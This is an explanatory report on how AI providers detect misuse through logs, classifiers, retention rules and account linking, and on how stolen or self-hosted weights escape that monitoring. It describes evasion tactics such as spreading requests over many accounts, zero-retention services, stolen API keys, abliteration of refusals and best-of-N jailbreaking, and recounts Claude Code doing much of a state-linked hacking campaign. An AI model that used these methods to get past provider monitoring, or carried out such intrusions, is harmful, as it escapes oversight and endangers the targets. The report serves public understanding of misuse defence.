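# How AI providers detect misuse, and what is lost when stolen models run on private hardware

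## Hosted, self-hosted and stolen models

Misuse detection means finding people who use AI models to do harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or running scams. Security specialists call these people threat actors. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies that run the models. A company keeps records of what its customers ask for, searches them for signs of misuse, closes accounts and sometimes publishes what it found. This works only if the model runs on computers that the company controls or rents. If a thief copied the model and ran it elsewhere, the company would have no records of how it was used.

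### Weights and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that produce gibberish and adjusts them little by little on an enormous amount of text, until the model predicts text well. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has so many weights that they fill terabytes of storage.

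Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A computer splits the user's request (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, puts them through a long chain of multiplications with the model's weights, and gets a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Anyone with the weights, the right software and enough hardware can do this without involving the company that trained the model.

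Inference also costs far less than training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so five dollars would buy a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. That price probably understates a thief's costs, because the thief must own or rent machines with enough memory to hold the weights, which a lone criminal may struggle to do but a government would not. Still, RAND listed only two things that a thief needs besides the weights: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from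 them.

Weights are also unusually convenient to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as a single digital object that somebody can copy whole, unlike the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Whoever controls the machine that runs a model can record its prompts and answers, because both pass through that machine. Often this is a provider, a company that runs a model and gives other people access to it. The provider is usually also the model's developer. Its records of use, or telemetry, can cover accounts, payments, network addresses, prompts, outputs and the model's calls to outside tools. The provider can also run classifiers, which are automated screens that score an input, an output or the model's internal state for signs of misuse.

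An operator is whoever runs a model on hardware they control. When the operator isn't the developer, the developer gets none of these records by default, because a model is a file of numbers that can't transmit anything on its own. The developer would receive reports of use only if the operator ran software that sent them, and a thief would have good reason not to.

### Five kinds of access

Most people use hosted AI models, which they reach over the internet while the weights stay on the machines of the provider or its cloud partner. The provider sees the traffic and can act on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking to biological misuse. In each case, Anthropic stopped the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared intelligence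 with the authorities and other companies when it thought this appropriate.

Software can also use a hosted model by sending requests through an API, an interface for programs. It identifies the customer's account with an API key, a secret string of characters. Anyone who steals the key can send requests as that customer.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. It is self-hosted when someone runs it on their own hardware. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home". The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report on Chinese AI models, found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely and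 that much of this use is hard to track. Most of these businesses are ordinary companies with nothing to hide, so an operator who was trying to hide would probably be even harder to track.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. This copies abilities but not weights, so the maker has a separate model to keep private, publish or sell access to. Distillation can be legitimate. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that American lawmakers object to it when it is done through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, or in breach of the original provider's terms.

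Stolen weights, finally, are weights that someone has copied from a developer without permission and that the developer has not released to the public.

| Situation | Who runs the model | Who holds the logs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted account | The provider, on its own or its cloud partner's machines | The provider, in some arrangements the cloud partner | The provider |
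| Stolen API key | The provider, as before | The provider, under the victim's name | The provider, or the key's rightful owner |
| Open-weight download | Whoever downloaded it | The same operator, if anyone keeps logs | Nobody, once the download is complete |
| Distilled copy | Whoever made the copy, or that maker's customers | The copy's operator; the original provider has only the queries that went into making it | The copy's operator; the original provider can close only the accounts that collected the outputs |
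| Stolen weights | The thief | The thief, if anyone | Nobody, short of seizing the machines |

(Plenty of people run an open-weight model on a hosting company's service instead of at home. The hosting company is then the provider, and the first row of the table applies to it.)

Stealing an API key, unlike stealing a model's weights, leaves the provider's monitoring in place, because the thief's prompts still run on the provider's machines. The telemetry attributes those requests to the key's owner, so the provider may for a while mistake the thief for the customer. But the logs also contain the prompts, outputs and network addresses, and a sudden change in the volume or subject of the requests could expose the thief, as could an unexpected bill. Once the provider or the customer cancels the key, the thief loses access to the model. RAND also distinguishes weight theft from the misuse of legitimate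 APIs, and its study covers only the former.

A provider's ability to see how a model is used depends on whose hardware runs the inference, so lawfulness is a poor guide to it. Using a stolen key is a crime, but the provider can still see the requests because they run on its hardware. When someone legally downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, the developer can't see how they use it.

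Stolen weights and downloaded weights are alike by that test, and presumably both can also be altered to remove a model's refusals. CBS News described "abliteration", a procedure that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told the broadcaster that every open-weight model has a version without those refusals. The procedure works on the weights, which a thief would also have.

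The important difference is that a stolen copy of a leading closed model could give its operator abilities that no public download offers, and the public might not know that anyone had them. Open-weight models are publicly known, and anyone can test what they can do. They are also usually somewhat behind the best models. The Chinese company Moonshot conceded that its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it claimed wins over some of them on particular tasks.

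### How well developers guard the weights

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked each company for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to obtain its weights illegally, and for an account of its defences. He wrote that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click. Reuters obtained the letters. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the agency's story, Alexandra Alper noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models, but that few cases of actual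 weight theft have come to light.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to its account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

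The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND interviewed some thirty experts and drew up a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. RAND began with the attackers. It sorted hacking operations into five classes by skill and resources, then defined each security level as whatever it takes to stop the matching class:

- Level one can likely stop amateurs, such as hobbyists and people who attack at random.
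- Level two can likely stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target in mind.
- Level three can likely stop criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- Level four can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, of a kind that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 times a year.
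- Level five is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Here RAND's wording turns cautious, and it asks only that one could "plausibly" claim to thwart most of them.

RAND's level three requires two independent layers of security, and staff can work with the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder. Level four requires four layers, isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Level five requires eight layers and a network with no outside connection except where the model is serving users. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level five.

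To convey how far apart the attackers are, RAND (2024) gave an example in its press release for the study. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most sophisticated state more than 80 per cent. (The study's estimates assume an average technology company with level-one defences, so neither figure is a forecast for OpenAI or Anthropic.)

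The December ratings, such as "level three", are informed judgements with considerable uncertainty. RAND offers its levels as guidance, not as a certification scheme, and says that judging a real system against them is difficult and even controversial. Its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought level-three measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

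The ratings are supported by a named source as well as the two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). By the same account, Anthropic conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers with advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level. The concession about insiders would fit a rating just short of level three, because level three is meant to stop insiders, among others.

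Both companies responded to the Financial Times report. According to the Greek outlet Protothema, OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and pointed to multiple layers of protection. The Israeli outlet ynet reports in *חשש בארה"ב* that Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on the computers it uses for development.

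If the ratings are roughly right, a successful thief would most likely be a state or someone working for one. States can also best afford the hardware to run a stolen model privately, and they have long experience keeping such operations secret.

For frontier models, though, this is largely prospective. The ratings describe how resistant the companies' systems are and include no finding that anyone has taken a model, as Newmoney's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* report states. RAND counted one earlier case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irreversibly. Nobody has shown publicly that a thief holds the weights of a current OpenAI or Anthropic model. But the lack of public evidence may not mean much, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never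 became public.

### The argument from stolen weights

Suppose someone stole the weights of a leading model and ran them on private machines. The concern about public warning can be set out in five steps.

1. Public knowledge of AI misuse comes largely from providers' records. It reaches the public mainly through threat reports, in which a provider describes misuse that it says it found and stopped.
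2. Those records exist only because the provider runs the model.
3. A thief who runs the weights privately leaves the provider no records. This follows almost directly from how inference works.
4. No other observer fills the gap. Here the argument is most exposed to evidence, because targets and security companies do discover attacks without any help from an AI provider (victim-side detection). Whether they can also establish which AI model an attacker used, a task that goes by the name of model attribution, is less clear.
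5. So serious misuse could go on without public warning. In particular, the public might miss a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that becomes known and could prompt precautions.

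## How providers detect misuse, and what they miss

Anthropic has a team that looks for people who misuse its Claude models. According to Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence*, the team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, improves the safeguards based on what it found, and shares the findings with governments, partners and the public. OpenAI also relies on logs, automated screens and account bans.

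Each technique needs at least one of three things: custody of inference, meaning the model runs on machines the provider controls or rents; retained data, because nobody can review a conversation the provider has deleted; and an identifiable account, so the provider can tell which requests belong together and whom to cut off. A provider that runs its own model has custody but often lacks retained data or an identifiable account, which causes most of the known gaps in detection.

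### What providers record, and for how long

Any provider that controls the servers running its model can record prompts, answers and account details. It decides separately how long to keep those records, and customers who handle secrets often want it to keep nothing.

OpenAI's developer documentation says that it logs API use by default to monitor for abuse. These logs can hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, but can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

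Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same 30 days for ordinary API traffic but much longer periods for anything suspicious. If a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same long periods for consumer accounts. (Consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats also allow it to keep a copy for up to five years, but Anthropic removes identifying details from that copy, which makes it less useful for tracing anyone.)

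| Records | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API prompts and responses, in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Consumer Claude chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude conversations flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for those flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
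| Prompts and answers under a zero-retention agreement | Not kept, with narrow exceptions |

The long retention periods help only if something flags the conversation before its text is deleted. Suppose a classifier misses an attacker's first API requests and nobody looks at the account for six weeks. By the time a later mistake exposes the attacker, the provider has probably deleted the text of those first requests.

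A cloud company may also hold the records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version Google manages on its own cloud, Amazon or Google processes the data and sets the retention terms.

### Screening conversations one at a time

Classifiers are the cheapest way to search millions of conversations. A classifier is typically a smaller model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. If new text scores above a threshold, the system blocks the request or flags it for review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company's generally released models ship with classifiers that run over Claude's inputs. Scoring the model's output as well helps catch dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions.

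A provider can also screen the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and choosing its next token. A small classifier trained on activations from harmful and harmless conversations can learn which patterns tend to go with a harmful subject. This takes little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. It may also work on prompts disguised with code words, since a model that answers such a prompt well has presumably represented its real meaning internally. Screening activations requires access to the model, because a transcript doesn't include them.

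All of this can happen while the model is running, so the provider has to run the model itself but doesn't have to store conversations. The contents list of one Anthropic risk report lists "real-time classifier guards" separately from "offline monitoring" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Offline monitoring means reviewing records afterwards, so it requires stored data.

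Real-time screening had some clear successes in 2026. In May, according to Anthropic's September report on misuse, a biological classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. But another researcher, working on bird flu, did all of the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says this was because the classifiers on its stronger models would have blocked it.

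Classifiers do much worse when the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Two researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, mostly with a stated therapeutic purpose, and the biological classifier let nearly all of it through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. It can't reliably infer a specialist's intentions from a technical question.

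A provider can also fail to turn its screening on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic controlled inference throughout this period.

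### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Almost all conversations are innocent, so most of the conversations that even a good classifier flags are innocent too. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of the malicious ones and 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. This produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

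In general, let *p* be the share of conversations that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

With *p* at one in 100,000, a better catch rate hardly helps. Even if a classifier caught every malicious conversation, fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Halving the false alarms would nearly double that share.

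So the provider puts the flagged conversations through a slower, stricter screen, perhaps a larger model that reads each one in full. Suppose this keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 81 malicious conversations and about 100 innocent ones, few enough for people to read. The provider has now missed 19 malicious conversations in total.

The 1 per cent figure is probably too low. The innocent conversations that the classifier wrongly flagged are the ones that are hard to judge, such as those of a security engineer testing her own company's network. If the stricter screen tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, many more than 100 false flags will remain.

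Even on the generous assumption, more than half of the remaining flags are false, and reading the conversation may not show which ones, because an engineer and an attacker can ask for the same network scan in the same words. The account's history is better evidence of which one is asking.

Suppose the 10 million conversations came from about a million accounts with ten conversations each, and that just five accounts produced all 100 malicious ones, with 20 each. Suppose also that the provider used only the original classifier, without the stricter screen, and ignored any account with fewer than three flags. If false alarms fell at random, about one innocent account in eight million would collect three flags, so the provider would most likely accuse no innocent users. Each malicious account would collect about 18 flags. Counting flags per account would work far better in this example than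 the stricter screen did, and it would require only stored scores and a reliable way to tell accounts apart.

In practice, false alarms aren't random. The security engineer sets off the classifier every working day, so her account will look very suspicious. Account history therefore narrows the search to people who regularly ask about dangerous things, and somebody still has to work out which of them have a good reason. An attacker can also keep each account's count low by spreading the same 100 conversations over 100 accounts. The provider then has to notice that the accounts are connected.

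### Patterns across conversations and accounts

Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from OpenAI of several conversations that each look like ordinary research but together appear to be preparation for a cyber attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, any one of which might look like a clumsy question, in the hope that one gets through.

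Anthropic's September report describes a large-scale example of this problem. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on fake dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, and the invented people talked to at least 25,000 real ones. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible in any single exchange.

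Providers can look for such patterns by having a model summarise each conversation in a sentence or two, grouping similar summaries and letting analysts read the groups instead of the conversations. An analyst might then notice thousands of role-plays with the same unusual instructions, even if nobody had trained a classifier to look for dating scams. To do this, the provider has to retain the conversations, or at least the summaries. Anthropic doesn't say how it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, but it found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

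Providers also link accounts by looking for details they share. People who open many accounts can fairly easily change the name on each one, but they tend to reuse payment cards, network addresses, email services and prompts, and to keep the same working hours. For instance, when Anthropic examined an account that had drafted a grant application on poxviruses, it traced the logins to proxies (intermediary servers that hide where traffic comes from) that a banned group of accounts had also used.

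The distillation campaigns of 2026 are the clearest case of misuse that is visible only when a provider looks at many accounts together. The companies behind them collected huge numbers of Claude's answers, often including its written-out reasoning. Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies with high confidence. It also gives traffic counts for five of them, which nobody outside Anthropic can easily check.

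| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

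A provider that looks at one account at a time could miss this, because the traffic from each account can look ordinary. Xiaomi's requests averaged about 13 per account per day. In one ten-day stretch, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, which would be fewer than six per account per day if it used all 5,380 accounts evenly. Many programmers send more than that in a morning. Alibaba sent far more per account. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each, though even that might look like traffic from a small company's software.

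The content of the requests exposed the campaigns more than the volume per account did. Alibaba's system added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and it is hard to find an innocent explanation for thousands of supposedly unrelated customers sending the same instruction. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic said that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts had exposed those campaigns, and that request metadata had led it to specific researchers. Google complained in the same month of a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other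 than English.

The five counts in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February figure. Companies may well have been copying more, but the two figures don't measure growth very well because they cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic had also built better tools for detecting copying.

Linking can also point to the wrong organisation. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access through the same proxy services. SenseTime, another of the seven, got part of its material by buying transcripts from data vendors, whose suppliers had logged the conversations of people using Claude through third-party apps and routing services. Those people were asking their own questions, so nothing in their prompts would have helped Anthropic link them to SenseTime.

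### Investigators, tips and bans

Automated systems produce a list of suspicious accounts. People then need to read retained conversations to decide what is going on. Anthropic says its staff can read the conversations it retains under its 30-day rule for its most capable models only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Only a small set of approved reviewers can use this process, and a tamper-proof log records each use. OpenAI also combines automated detection with human review, and Apostol (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* that the company may pass threats of violence to the police.

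Investigations often uncover much more than the activity that was first flagged. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's classifier had already blocked every exchange about the grant application, but investigators kept going because the proposal described the research as civilian even though it was to take place at a military institute. They found that the requests came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

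Users also reveal a lot about themselves. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, and learned that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a security company.

Some cases start with a tip from outside the provider. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that was using Claude to produce material for a local radio station. The tip helped Anthropic start its review, and the project independently confirmed who was involved. A tip can alert a provider to misuse it hasn't noticed, but the provider still needs an account and records to check the tip against.

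Anthropic bans accounts once it has confirmed misuse, but this stops the person only until they get another account. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Alibaba moved its traffic to its second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic now sometimes demands proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, which makes new accounts harder to get.

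New safeguards last longer than bans. After the radio station case, Anthropic built automated detection of the operation's habits, which should catch others who work the same way. It also strengthened the safeguards on Fable 5, its most capable widely available model. When Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on hacking problems, those safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

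### Customers whose conversations the provider doesn't keep

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company store their data, so providers offer some of them zero data retention, under which the provider processes a request and then discards the prompt and answer. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for this and makes them responsible for their own users' behaviour. It still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, so that people can review them. According to its help pages, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention, and can store content where it needs to combat misuse.

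Classifiers can therefore still screen each request as it arrives, but the provider mostly loses the ability to compare requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing zero-retention checks assess each interaction individually, while some serious risks appear only across several. A provider can keep classifier scores after deleting the conversations, as Anthropic does, so it could still count flags per account. But it couldn't read the flagged conversations or search old ones for something that nobody had known to look for at the time.

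The privacy terms that protect a hospital's records also protected the operator of the chikungunya platform and its users. Anthropic found that the operator used a zero-retention service to hide the platform's content, and that users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans.

Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models. According to its help pages, the rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies to Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, on every platform that offers them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps private, also wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because it feared exposing the questions.

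Both companies then looked for a compromise. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the customer.

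Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic, which customers can store in their own cloud accounts. Customers who choose fully automated review receive the alerts directly, and their own staff investigate. This suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the bank wants to learn of the misuse. But if the customer is responsible for the misuse, it would be investigating itself, and Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether it also receives the alerts. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention, so some of its strongest models temporarily ran with less monitoring than the June rule had called for.

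OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for specific customers if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But its terms promise those customers written notice in advance, which would give a customer who is misusing the model time to leave.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the provider's systems can still read conversations under both compromises. Even when employees can't see a conversation, software has to unlock it to scan it, and the provider's software still reads the traffic when the customer owns the storage. The provider can also refuse to serve anyone who won't accept the monitoring, because the requests still run through a model it controls.

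### Stolen keys and resellers

Account records point to the wrong person when someone other than the account holder sends the requests. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks with Claude's help. Anthropic, which calls the operation GTG-50029, says it ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist used software to find keys that their owners had accidentally exposed, and alternated between them so the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The hacktivist broke into the systems of at least 14 of the 42 organisations Anthropic counted as targets.

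Anthropic carried the hacktivist's traffic for a month, which is a long time. Once investigators found the records, though, they were evidently detailed enough for Anthropic to count the targets, describe the tools and estimate how much data the hacktivist had taken.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one stolen key for about three weeks. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into handing over its keys and from then on ran attacks through the vendor's account. A follow-up campaign attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days but failed to reach its target, an unreleased Claude model. In all these cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into Anthropic itself.

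A provider can spot a stolen key by a sudden change in a customer's requests only if it has stored data on that customer's usual requests. Anthropic says that stolen enterprise credentials are difficult to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. A key stolen from a security company is especially hard to detect because the company's ordinary traffic already looks like hacking.

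Resellers also make misuse harder to detect, because they put many people behind one account. The poxvirus grant application came through a reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted the whole application in about an hour. Anthropic would have learned little about the scientist by counting the account's flags, because the account's history mixed all the customers' work. Anthropic could ban the reseller without learning who most of the customers were.

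Some resellers defraud their customers. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude. Anthropic found that the group was sending customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. As a result, a stranger's misuse of Claude could appear to come from one of these customers, whose own conversations had gone to a company they had never heard of.

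### Work split between providers, and delay

A provider can search only its own records. The operators of the fake dating apps used Claude for the invented people's conversations, another company's small model to suggest replies for the real people they had hired, and an image model for the profile pictures. The chikungunya platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic would have a record of what reached Claude, but the competitor would have the records of the requests sent to its model.

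Companies can fix some of this by sharing information. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies in both cases. But it had to detect the operation first, and a user who gave each provider only harmless-looking pieces might never be detected by any of them.

Delay matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Propaganda takes time to write and longer to find an audience, and Anthropic says it can sometimes spot an influence operation at the planning stage. One French advertising agency had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites by the time Anthropic removed its account, but hardly any real readers had noticed. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the project was still at a very early stage.

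Hacking leaves providers much less time to detect misuse. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token (a credential that works much like a key) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that caught this within a day would have been fast compared with the other cases here, but still too late for that victim.

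## What published threat reports show, and how far to trust them

OpenAI published its first threat report, about hackers working for governments, in February 2024, at the same time as Microsoft. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published that October, reports more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that the company had disrupted since the start of the year. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the total since February 2024 at over 40.

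Both counts work out to about two a month, although ChatGPT gained an enormous number of users between the two periods. The counts may not use the same definitions, but the steady pace suggests that they depend partly on how many cases OpenAI can investigate. That makes them a poor guide to whether misuse is growing.

Google published its first analysis of AI misuse in January 2025, when it had mostly seen attackers use AI to save time. By November, attackers were also deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Anthropic published a threat report in March 2025. In 2026, OpenAI often published one or two cases at a time. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

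OpenAI and Google published more reports after September 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The 16 November edition of Google's tracker covers hackers who automate their attacks.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group") and suspects was state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, which can run commands on a computer, and connected it to freely available tools for testing network security. Claude then did much of the hacking. It scouted targets, broke in, moved between machines, copied data out, and decided what to do next and what to take.

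*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group 100 out of 100 on a risk scale that its authors had devised at Anthropic. The group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It stood out because it had handed so much of the operation to Claude. It looked fairly ordinary by a conventional measure, the number of hacking techniques used. It used 30, and several attackers with low risk scores used more.

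Outsiders would also find this part of the story hardest to check. A victim's logs could show that someone broke in, what tools they used and how fast they worked, but probably not whether Claude or a person had chosen each step. The best evidence for that is the conversations with Claude, which only Anthropic and the attackers would normally have.

A sceptic could add that Anthropic has something to gain from the story. The case advertises how capable Anthropic's product is, even if it is embarrassing that spies used it. Guru and colleagues conclude that defenders will need to use AI as skilfully and urgently as attackers do, and Anthropic sells AI to defenders. Google is in the same position. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google warned in November 2026 that people can't keep up with attacks at machine speed, and suggested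 that Gemini and other frontier models could help.

Checking a report's claims against independent evidence is a better test than asking whether its publisher had a motive to exaggerate, since a motive isn't evidence that it did. For several cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses that the attackers used. A company can search its own logs for them. A match would show that the attackers had been there, but not how much of the work Claude had done.

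The general claim about automation has held up fairly well. In September 2026 Anthropic said that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working, and that free software such as the automated security-testing tool PentAGI now reproduces much of it. Two months later Google reported that an attacker had used a platform built on PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia. This makes Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

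### The 832 banned accounts

A single case can't show how common a type of misuse is. Guru and colleagues tried to give a broader picture by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards flagged some of these accounts, and human investigators found others.

For each account, Anthropic wrote a summary of what the user had done. Guru and colleagues then matched the actions in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that hackers use. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The most common activity was building malware, which 560 of the 832 users did. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others inside a network they have broken into.

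They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines three things:

- the user's threat profile, meaning how dangerous the person appears to be
- how much Claude contributed to the harm that the user wanted to do
- the impact, whether it had already happened or was only possible

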